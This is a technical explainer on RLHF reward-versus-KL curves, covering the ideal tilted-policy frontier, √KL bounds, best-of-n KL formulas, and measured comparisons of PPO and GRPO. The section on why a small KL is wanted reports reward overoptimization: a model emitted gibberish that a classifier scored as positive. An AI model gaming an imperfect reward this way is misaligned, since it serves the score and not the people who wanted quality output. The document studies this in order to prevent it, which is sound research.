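# Reward against KL divergence: what the curve shows about methods for aligning language models

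## Reward, KL divergence and the plot that joins them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give the responses people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a numerical score, and training then raises the language model's average score. Most versions also penalize the language model for moving away from the model that training started from, and this movement is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers often plot the score against the KL divergence to compare training methods, and much of the disagreement about which method is best is about how to read that plot.

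### The policy, the reference and the reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a given prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x). Training changes the policy by making some responses more likely and others less likely.

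The reference policy, π_ref, is the starting model, and it normally stays frozen while the trained model changes. It is usually a model that has just undergone supervised fine-tuning, or training to imitate example responses. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

The score comes from a reward model. In the standard recipe labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such picks into numbers by setting the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

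P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores r that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and a reward of 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a 3 from another.

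The human choices are noisy, too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later work, people picked the best of four responses. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%.

With these pieces in place, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

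The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The penalty coefficient β (some papers write λ or τ) is the amount of reward that one more unit of KL must add to be worthwhile. The formula has barely changed since 2019, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it in this form.

### KL divergence, worked in nats

The definition is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

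where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference policy's, over the trained model's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training changes these to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B, so the KL is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Always answering A would raise expected reward to 1 and the KL to ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The last 0.1 of reward therefore adds 0.325 nats, nearly as much as the first 0.4. At β = 0.5 the objective is 0.500 for the reference policy, 0.716 for the 90/10 policy and 0.653 for the policy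 that always answers A, so stopping short of certainty is better here.

The KL divergence also depends on where the model starts. If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, the KL divergence of the same 90/10 policy would be 3.82 nats, more than ten times as much. This direction, called reverse KL, is large when the trained model often produces responses that the reference policy would hardly ever produce. The other direction averages over the reference policy's responses and gives a different number (0.511 nats in the first example). Because the two directions can differ, KL is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners call it one.

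Summing over every response a real model might give is infeasible, so researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the trained model, computing each one's log-probability under both models, and averaging the differences. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the KL divergence is a total over the whole response. A KL of 10 nats means that a typical response from the trained model is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under that model as under the reference policy.

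### Why people want it small

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, usually the starting model's. As the policy moves away from the starting model, it produces text unlike those responses, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and no KL penalty. The model produced the same string of gibberish for every passage, ending in "easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated it 99.97% likely to be positive. Milder versions of this, in which the reward rises while true quality falls, are the main practical worry about training against an imperfect reward.

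The KL penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do, but it doesn't correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the model still maximizes the flawed reward, only within a smaller region. In an accident at OpenAI, a bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language working. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, and it wrote it coherently.

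People also want a small KL to preserve the starting model's many abilities that the reward does not measure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on new tasks and then tested them on unrelated old ones. The KL between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much the model forgot. (This KL was taken in the other direction, averaging over the starting model's outputs.) A quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.71 for language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) later reported that larger KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but that the correlation was often negative on another. Each correlation was based on only six trained models. So KL probably helps predict forgetting, though how much seems to depend on the data.

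### Four methods in outline

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, alternates between sampling responses from the current model and adjusting the model on that batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with experiments on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO's clipping rule removes the incentive to change a probability by more than about 20% from what it was when the model produced the batch. Small changes can still add up to a large one over many batches, so RLHF adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For language models, PPO needs a reward model and a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come.

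Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. It also samples from the current model, but it draws a group of responses to each prompt (64 in that paper) and compares each response's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value model. The rewards can come from a reward model or an automatic check of the answer.

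Best-of-n does not train the language model. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, so each final response takes n times the usual compute. The selected responses still follow a probability distribution, so best-of-n has a KL divergence from the reference policy, as any other policy does, and this divergence grows with n.

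Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and rearranges it so that the comparisons train the language model directly. The method, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), uses a fixed set of compared pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. DPO needs no separate reward model. It also draws no samples from the model during training, so researchers call it an offline method and call PPO and GRPO online methods.

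### Plotting reward against KL

These methods are tuned with different parameters: n in best-of-n, mainly β in DPO, and both β and the length of training in PPO and GRPO. A β of 0.1 in DPO can't be compared directly with an n of 16 in best-of-n, but every resulting policy has an average reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy, so we can compare the policies by plotting reward against KL.

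The plot has KL divergence on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical. The reference policy sits at KL zero, and each trained model is a point to its right. Varying a method's tuning parameter, or saving the model at intervals during training, gives a series of points that form the method's achieved curve. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) call these reward-KL tradeoff curves and consider one method better than another when its curve dominates the other's. For a given reward and reference policy, no curve can rise above the ideal frontier, which is the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at each KL.

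Ziegler and colleagues drew an early plot of this kind for a small model with 124 million parameters. Their reward was a known classifier, so they could estimate the ideal frontier by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. PPO fell well short of this frontier after two million training episodes, the number used in their main experiments, but much longer training closed most of the gap. Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL because a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement. They made 22 training runs at various settings and measured both quantities after every 100 steps. Others put win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against the reference policy, on the vertical axis. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes comparing methods by win rate at a given KL as customary.

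The plot of reward against training steps is much more familiar. It shows how quickly a method learns and how much computation it uses, but not how far the model has moved, which the KL measures. In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows a GRPO run of about a million episodes with β set to zero. The reward climbs, while the KL, plotted separately, rises and then fluctuates, which the reward curve alone would not reveal. A higher learning rate can make the reward rise faster per step simply because the model moves further per step, so the fast and slow runs may lie on the same curve when reward is plotted against KL.

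### Aiming at a target KL

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In theory, each β has one best policy and therefore one KL, so fully trained runs would end at the same KL. The differences are less surprising given how far from the optimum their PPO runs stopped.

Their remedy was to fix the KL and let β vary. During training a controller computes the relative error,

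e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL,

limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. With a target of 10 nats and a current KL of 15, the error is 0.5, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the KL stays too high, 35 such adjustments double β and the penalty pulls the model back. At 9 nats β falls by 1% and the model gets a little more room. The target works as a KL budget. Ziegler and colleagues set it at 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, on continuations of about 24 tokens, while for summarization they kept β fixed.

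Schulman and colleagues had already tried something similar when they introduced PPO, halving or doubling β to hold the KL near a target, but they measured the KL from the policy before each update, not from a fixed starting point. Adaptive control did not last as the default in RLHF. According to Lambert, practitioners have since gone back to a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term at all. Without a target, the final KL is again a result of the run, and readers learn it only if someone measures and reports it.

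Suppose a new method reaches a reward of 2.6 at 12 nats from the reference policy, while the old method reached 2.0 at 5 nats. If the old method would also have reached 2.6 when trained on to 12 nats, the gain is a movement along the curve, and a longer run or a lower β would have produced it. If the old method would have reached only 2.2 at 12 nats, at least 0.4 of the gain is a shift of the curve, meaning more reward for the same KL. The final scores alone can't distinguish between these two cases.

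## The ideal frontier and what its slope and curvature mean

Whether a higher reward at a higher KL is a real improvement depends partly on the highest reward any policy could reach at each KL. This limit has an exact form for a given reward function and reference policy. The policies that reach it have a short formula, which follows from the training objective with a little algebra. The derivation is easiest for a single prompt, so the notation omits x until later.

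### The tilted policy

The tilted policy is

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. Each response's reference probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. At β = 0.5, a response that scores one point above another becomes e², or 7.4, times as probable relative to it as before. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, so, as Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out, the formula only reweights what the starting model can already produce. Z also has to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that this is automatic when the reward has an upper limit.

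To see why this policy is the best one, take any policy q. The definition gives log π_ref(y) = log π_β(y) − r(y)/β + log Z. Substituting this into KL(q ‖ π_ref), multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_q[r] − β·KL(q ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β·KL(q ‖ π_β).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, the first term is the same for every q, and the second is zero when q is the tilted policy and negative otherwise. So the tilted policy is the unique maximizer, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z.

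In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.5, the tilted policy gives A a probability of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881 and achieves an objective of 0.7169. The 90/10 policy achieves 0.7160. Its KL divergence from the tilted policy is 0.0018 nats, and multiplying this by β gives the 0.0009 difference between the two objectives.

A real network can't represent every distribution, so Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes training as matching a target, the tilted policy. Among the policies the network can represent, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the tilted policy maximizes the objective. The mathematics comes from control theory.

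### Why the slope equals β

Suppose the tilted policy for some β has reward R and KL divergence K. No other policy q has a higher objective, so

E_q[r] ≤ R + β·[KL(q ‖ π_ref) − K].

If q stays within K nats, the bracket is zero or negative and q earns at most R. The tilted policies therefore make up the ideal frontier. The inequality also means that every policy lies on or below the straight line with slope β through (K, R), so the line touches the frontier at that point without crossing it.

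Calculus gives the same result and some useful formulas. Let t = 1/β and define

ψ(t) = log E_ref[exp(t·r)].

Differentiating once gives E_ref[r·exp(t·r)] / E_ref[exp(t·r)], which is the tilted policy's average reward. Its log-ratio to the reference policy is t·r − ψ(t) for each response, and averaging that over its own responses gives the KL divergence. So

reward = ψ′(t) and KL = t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t).

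The second derivative ψ″(t) is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. When t increases slightly, reward grows at the rate ψ″(t) and KL at the rate t·ψ″(t), a formula that also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025). The slope of reward against KL is the ratio of these rates, 1/t, which equals β.

The penalty coefficient β is thus the exchange rate between KL divergence and reward. At the point where β = 0.25, allowing another 0.1 nats of divergence raises the best possible reward by about 0.025. Moving right along the frontier increases t and decreases β, so the slope keeps falling. The curve is therefore concave, and each further nat adds less reward than the one before.

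### Penalties and hard limits

The reward and the reference policy determine ψ, and ψ determines the whole curve. Changing β moves the optimum along that curve without changing the curve itself. Two teams that use different values of β and train to the optimum will report different rewards and KLs, but neither has found a better method.

A value of β doesn't mean much without the scale of the reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Doubling every reward while keeping β fixed therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

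A hard limit on KL leads to the same policies as a KL penalty. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states the problem as maximizing reward with KL no greater than a fixed limit. The solution is again a tilted policy, and β is now the Lagrange multiplier, set so that the policy's KL equals the limit. Since KL rises steadily with t, each limit has only one such β. Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller was in effect a search for this value. In practice, the hard limit has the advantage that rescaling the reward doesn't change its solution.

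### Small KL, and normally distributed rewards

Close to the reference policy, every frontier has the same shape. For small t, ψ(t) is approximately t times the mean reward plus ½t² times its variance, both measured under the reference policy. The gain over the reference policy is then about t·Var(r) and the KL about ½t²·Var(r). Eliminating t gives

gain ≈ √(2·Var(r)·KL).

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (2013) developed expansions of this kind to find how far off a simulation's average could be if its assumptions were slightly wrong. Near zero, the reward gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence. The slope at zero is therefore infinite, and the first fraction of a nat adds far more reward than any later fraction of the same size. This early gain depends only on how much the reference policy's responses vary in reward, so there is no gain if they all score the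 same.

The next term in the expansion depends on skewness. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derived it in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* for the general case in which one score is optimized and another is used to judge the result. When the two scores are the same, their formula adds KL × σ × skewness / 3, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, so a long tail of unusually good responses raises the curve and a long tail of bad ones lowers it. They tested their forecasts only up to a KL of 0.1 nats.

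If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution, the square root is exact at every KL. Then ψ(t) is the mean times t plus ½σ²t², with no further terms, so the gain is σ²/β, the KL is σ²/(2β²), and

gain = σ√(2·KL).

With σ = 1, a KL of two nats allows a gain of 2 and eight nats a gain of 4, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. The slope is 0.5 at the first point and 0.25 at the second, equal to β in each case. The tilted policy's rewards are also normal, with the same spread but a higher mean. At eight nats, the reference policy would match or beat the tilted policy's median reward about once in 32,000 attempts.

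The formula also shows how weak some penalties are. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum is at a KL divergence of 50 nats and a reward gain of ten standard deviations. Rewards are very unlikely to stay normally distributed that far out, and training usually stops long before that point, so β is a poor guide to where the model ended up.

With many prompts, the same β applies to all of them, and the frontier plots average reward against average KL. Prompts whose rewards vary more have a larger KL. Take two prompts with normally distributed rewards, one with σ = 1 and the other with σ = 2. At β = 1, their KLs are 0.5 and 2 nats and their reward gains are 1 and 4, so the average gain is 2.5 at an average KL of 1.25 nats. If each prompt had a KL of 1.25 nats instead, the average gain would be 2.37. A separate KL limit for every prompt is therefore stricter than a limit on the average, and gives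 a lower curve.

### Pass/fail rewards

Many tasks have only right and wrong answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time. Tilting multiplies the odds of success, which start at 1 to 4, by exp(1/β). This gives the following frontier.

| Success rate | β | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1.86 | 0.03 |
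| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.54 |
| 1.00 | approaches 0 | 1.61 |

The curve stops rising at log 5 = 1.61 nats. In general, the end point is the logarithm of one over the base success rate, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time could need up to 4.6 nats. At the end point, the policy is what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with wrong answers removed and correct answers kept in their original proportions.

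A policy can move further than 1.61 nats from the reference policy, but the reward can't rise any more. If one particular correct answer had a probability of 0.02 under the reference policy, a model that always gives that answer would have a KL of log 50 = 3.91 nats and the same perfect reward. Dymetman emphasizes that without a KL penalty, the objective is equal for this policy and the one at 1.61 nats, since every policy that is always correct scores 1. A KL budget of 3 nats doesn't limit the reward here, and no positive β corresponds to it.

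The small-KL formula is accurate at the start of this curve. At a success rate of 0.3, the true gain is 0.100, the square root alone gives 0.095, and adding the skewness term gives 0.101. The formula is less accurate at the far end, where the square root gives a gain of 0.72 and the true gain is 0.80. For still larger KLs, the square root keeps rising after the true curve has become flat.

### Mroueh's upper bound

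Earlier experiments with reinforcement learning and best-of-n found that reward grew roughly in proportion to √KL. Mroueh showed that, for every policy, the gain in reward has an upper bound proportional to √KL, provided that rewards under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian. Rewards are sub-Gaussian if, for some σ, ψ(t) minus t times the mean reward is never more than ½σ²t². Roughly, this means their tails are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with variance σ².

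The proof is short. No policy's objective exceeds β log Z, so for any policy and any positive t,

gain ≤ KL/t + σ²t/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). That is the bound.

The σ in this bound describes the tails and can be larger than the standard deviation. In the pass/fail example, using the standard deviation of 0.4 would give a limit of 0.72, which is below the true gain of 0.80. Any reward between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.5, which gives a valid limit of 0.90.

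Mroueh concludes that no algorithm can exceed this bound. Only a different distribution of rewards can raise it, such as one from a reference policy that occasionally produces exceptionally good responses. If the distribution has somewhat fatter, "sub-gamma" tails, the bound gains an extra term proportional to KL itself.

### The gain as a sum of two divergences

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the bound with an equation. For the tilted policy, the log-ratio log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] equals r(y)/β − log Z. Its average over the tilted policy's responses is KL(π_β ‖ π_ref), and its average over the reference policy's responses is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_β). Subtracting the second average from the first removes log Z, and multiplying by β gives

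gain = β · [KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_β)].

The sum in brackets, which adds the KL divergences in both directions, is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the pass/fail example with a success rate of 0.5, the two divergences are 0.223 and 0.193 nats, and multiplying their sum by 0.721 gives the expected 0.30.

The identity holds for any tilted distribution as long as the averages are finite, with no other assumption about tails. It generally fails for policies that aren't tilted. A similar relation holds between any two tilted policies with the same reward and reference, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this relation to infer the effective β from measured changes in reward and distribution.

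Monteiro Paes and colleagues claim that their theorem "disproves the previously believed scaling" of √KL, and they describe the earlier upper bound as non-achievable. The normal case contradicts both statements if they are meant generally. In that case the two divergences are equal, so their sum is 2·KL, and β is σ/√(2·KL). Multiplying this sum by β gives σ√(2·KL), so the new identity agrees with the square-root law, and the tilted policy reaches Mroueh's bound exactly.

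The identity rules out √KL as an exact law for every reward, and the pass/fail curve is enough to show this. A reward with a fatter tail departs from √KL in the other direction. If rewards under the reference policy follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of g requires a KL of g − log(1 + g). The largest possible gain is then 3.5 at two nats and 10.4 at eight, compared with 2 and 4 in the normal case. The curve approaches a straight line with slope 1, and for β of 1 or less Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum. A language model with a limit on response length has finitely many possible responses, so its frontier must eventually flatten, but it could resemble any of these curves over the range that researchers measure.

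The gain in reward is exactly proportional to √KL for normal rewards. This is also a good approximation for nearly any reward at small KL, and an upper bound when the reward's tails are thin. The identity is more general, but it doesn't by itself give the gain as a function of KL, because β and the second divergence also change along the curve in a way that depends on the reward.

### Estimating the frontier without training

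The second result of Monteiro Paes and colleagues is probably the more useful one. They rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference policy:

gain = Cov_ref(r, w), with w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The weight w is the tilted policy's probability divided by the reference policy's, and its average under the reference policy is 1. We can compute every term in the formula from the reference policy and the reward, so we can find out how well the tilted policy would do without training it.

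Researchers estimate the curve by drawing n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scoring them, and computing exp(r/β) for each. The average of these values estimates Z, and dividing each value by that average gives the response's weight. The weighted average of the rewards estimates the tilted policy's reward. Dividing that reward by β and subtracting log Z gives an estimate of the KL. Repeating the calculation on the same responses with other values of β traces the curve.

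Ziegler and colleagues reweighted samples this way in 2019, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses 8,192 responses per prompt to stand in for an ideal form of reinforcement learning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues wanted a frontier against which to measure PPO, GRPO and best-of-n, so they drew 10,000 responses per prompt for a safety task and a summarization task, and varied β from 0.01 to 10. Their frontier applies to the reward model's scores, which may differ from true quality.

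With n samples, the method can't estimate the curve beyond a KL of log n, because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on the single best response. For 10,000 samples that limit is 9.21 nats, and the estimated curve for the safety task ends at 9.14. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved in a fairly general setting that accurate reweighting takes about exp(KL) samples, which is roughly 3,000 at 8 nats, 160,000 at 12 and 500 million at 20. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider about a thousand samples enough, since their curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlap over most of the range, but a thousand samples can't reach past 6.9 nats.

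The estimates also fall below the true frontier before they end, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues observed with 10 and 100 samples. For normally distributed rewards with σ = 1, the best of 10,000 responses scores about 3.85 on average, while the true frontier at 9.21 nats is 4.29. An algorithm measured near the right edge of such a plot will therefore look closer to the ideal frontier than it is.

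## How close best-of-n and reinforcement learning come to the ideal frontier

Best-of-n often achieves more reward than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence, according to the review of earlier work in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). The comparison is simplest when each method is evaluated on the same reward it optimizes, because flaws in the reward model then don't matter.

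### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Rank the reference policy's possible responses to a prompt by reward, and describe each one by its quantile u, the fraction of responses that score no higher. If there are no ties and every single response is very improbable, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for one draw. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The density for one draw is 1, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of the two probabilities, and

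KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u].

Under best-of-n, the average of log u is −1/n. This gives the usual formula,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on n, not on the prompt or the reward. It gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 3.62 for best-of-100 and 8.21 for best-of-10,000. Once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats.

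Beirami and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. A response with probability p under the reference policy occupies an interval of reward quantiles of width p. If the interval runs from a to b, best-of-n gives the response probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Treating the interval as one response averages the density ratio across it, which can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

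The formula log n − (n − 1)/n can overstate the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original model. Suppose the model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches always giving the better response, which has a KL of log 2, or about 0.693 nats. At n = 10 the true KL is 0.685 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. At n = 100 the true KL is still just under log 2, while the formula gives 3.62 and keeps rising with n.

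The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If that response is a paragraph with a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, the error is negligible at any practical n. But for a prompt with a short answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula clearly too high at n of about 20.

They also propose an estimator that uses ε, the reference policy's probability of the response that best-of-n actually selected:

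(1 − ε)ⁿ·[log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]·log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

This reduces to the usual formula when nε is small and approaches log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives the selected response, when nε is large. In the two-response example it gives 0.687 nats at n = 10, very close to the true value. Averaging it over repeated runs of best-of-n gives an estimate of the policy's KL. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is never below the true KL. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with the conjecture.

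If anything, plots that use the old formula overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n, so correcting the formula makes the method look better.

### How much reward best-of-n gives up

If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-n gains the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and the ideal gain is √(2·KL).

| n | KL (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Ideal gain at that KL | KL the tilted policy needs for the gain of best-of-n |
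|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.14 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 7.42 |

Best-of-n gets 91% of the ideal gain at n = 4 and 95% at n = 10,000. It falls slightly short because it uses only the ranking of responses. The tilted policy weights each response by exp(r/β), which also reflects how much better one response is than another.

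The size of the loss depends on the distribution of rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, showed that when no two responses tie, best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy if and only if rewards have a maximum and the shortfall below it is exponentially distributed. If the average shortfall is c, best-of-n is the tilted policy with β = c/(n − 1), so it lies on the frontier for every n and there is no loss.

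Best-of-n falls much further short of the ideal if that distribution is reversed, so that rewards have an exponential tail upwards. With a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 gains 4.19, while the ideal gain at the same KL is 5.48. Best-of-n can also fall short when there are few possible responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 often returns the mediocre second response and achieves only about two-thirds of the ideal gain. In this example, best-of-n doesn't come close to the frontier until n is about 50.

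Best-of-n does especially well when the vertical axis shows win rate. The reward is then in effect the quantile, and best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of its comparisons with the reference policy if there are no ties. Best-of-4 wins 80%, and no policy with the same KL can win more than about 80.4%. *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a general result by Gui and colleagues, who showed that best-of-n comes close to maximizing win rate minus a KL penalty.

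Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as responses get longer, in the sense that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by response length, tends to zero. They let the KL budget grow in proportion to length and set n to the exponential of that budget. Their proof assumes that tokens are independent of each other and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

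These theorems are a weak guide to practice. They allow the total divergence between the policies to grow, provided it grows more slowly than response length. The required n also rises quickly with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs n = 22,000 and a 200-token response needs 485 million. In numerical checks by Yang and colleagues, however, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for every n up to 1,000 on randomly generated models with more than 1,000 possible responses.

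Soft best-of-n, a small change to the method, removes the remaining loss as n grows. It draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for a fixed β, the KL divergence between its distribution and the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, the bound is 0.13 nats at n = 100, but at β = 0.1 the same bound requires about 42,000 draws.

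A method that gains less reward than best-of-n at the same KL can still gain more for the same amount of computation. Beirami and colleagues also analyze rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. With normally distributed rewards and a KL of 3.62 nats, it gains 2.31, while best-of-100 gains 2.51 at the same KL. But rewind-and-repeat needs only 37 draws on average, and best-of-37 would gain about 2.13.

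### PPO and GRPO against the estimated frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured best-of-n, PPO and GRPO against their estimated frontier on two tasks. For summarization, they used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model of the same size. For safety, they used BeaverTails, a set of prompts that invite harmful answers, with the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model and a reward model they trained on human safety preferences.

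They varied n from 1 to 10,000 and computed the KL divergence of best-of-n with the estimator of Beirami and colleagues. For each reinforcement learning algorithm, they tried 13 combinations of penalty coefficient, learning rate and other settings on the safety task and 15 on summarization. Each run gave a series of checkpoints, and their main plot shows one run per algorithm and task, chosen for a high reward and a smooth curve.

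Best-of-n lay on or near the estimated frontier at every n, while PPO and GRPO were well below it at every KL tested. The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within the plotted range, which ended at a KL of 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarization.

| Method | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
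| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

On the safety task, GRPO and PPO both achieved about three-quarters of the largest gain on the frontier. On summarization, GRPO achieved 73% and PPO 55%. The two best PPO runs on summarization were too noisy for the main plot, and the PPO run shown there reached only 0.187.

### How reinforcement learning spends KL

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had earlier reported a similar result, comparing PPO with best-of-n on models from the GPT-3 family. It described KL as a resource and found that PPO used far more of it than best-of-n to optimize the reward. The KL of best-of-n grew with log n, reaching about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. For PPO without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

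The evidence that PPO wastes KL is that it got less reward at the same KL. The different growth rates don't by themselves show waste, because training steps and n are different tuning parameters and there is no reason for KL to grow at the same rate in both. Suppose an ideal learner stays on the frontier and raises 1/β by the same amount at every step. With normal rewards, its KL is σ²/(2β²), which also grows with the square of the number of steps, while its reward rises linearly.

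PPO can waste KL because many changes to a policy increase the KL without affecting the reward. A model might drift towards a favorite opening phrase or, as in the pass/fail example, settle on one correct answer among many. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty moved PPO closer to the frontier by raising the reward it reached at a given KL, as measured by the reward model used in training. Most of their PPO runs used no penalty and largely default settings, so their comparison probably understates how well PPO can do.

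### Are the algorithms at fault?

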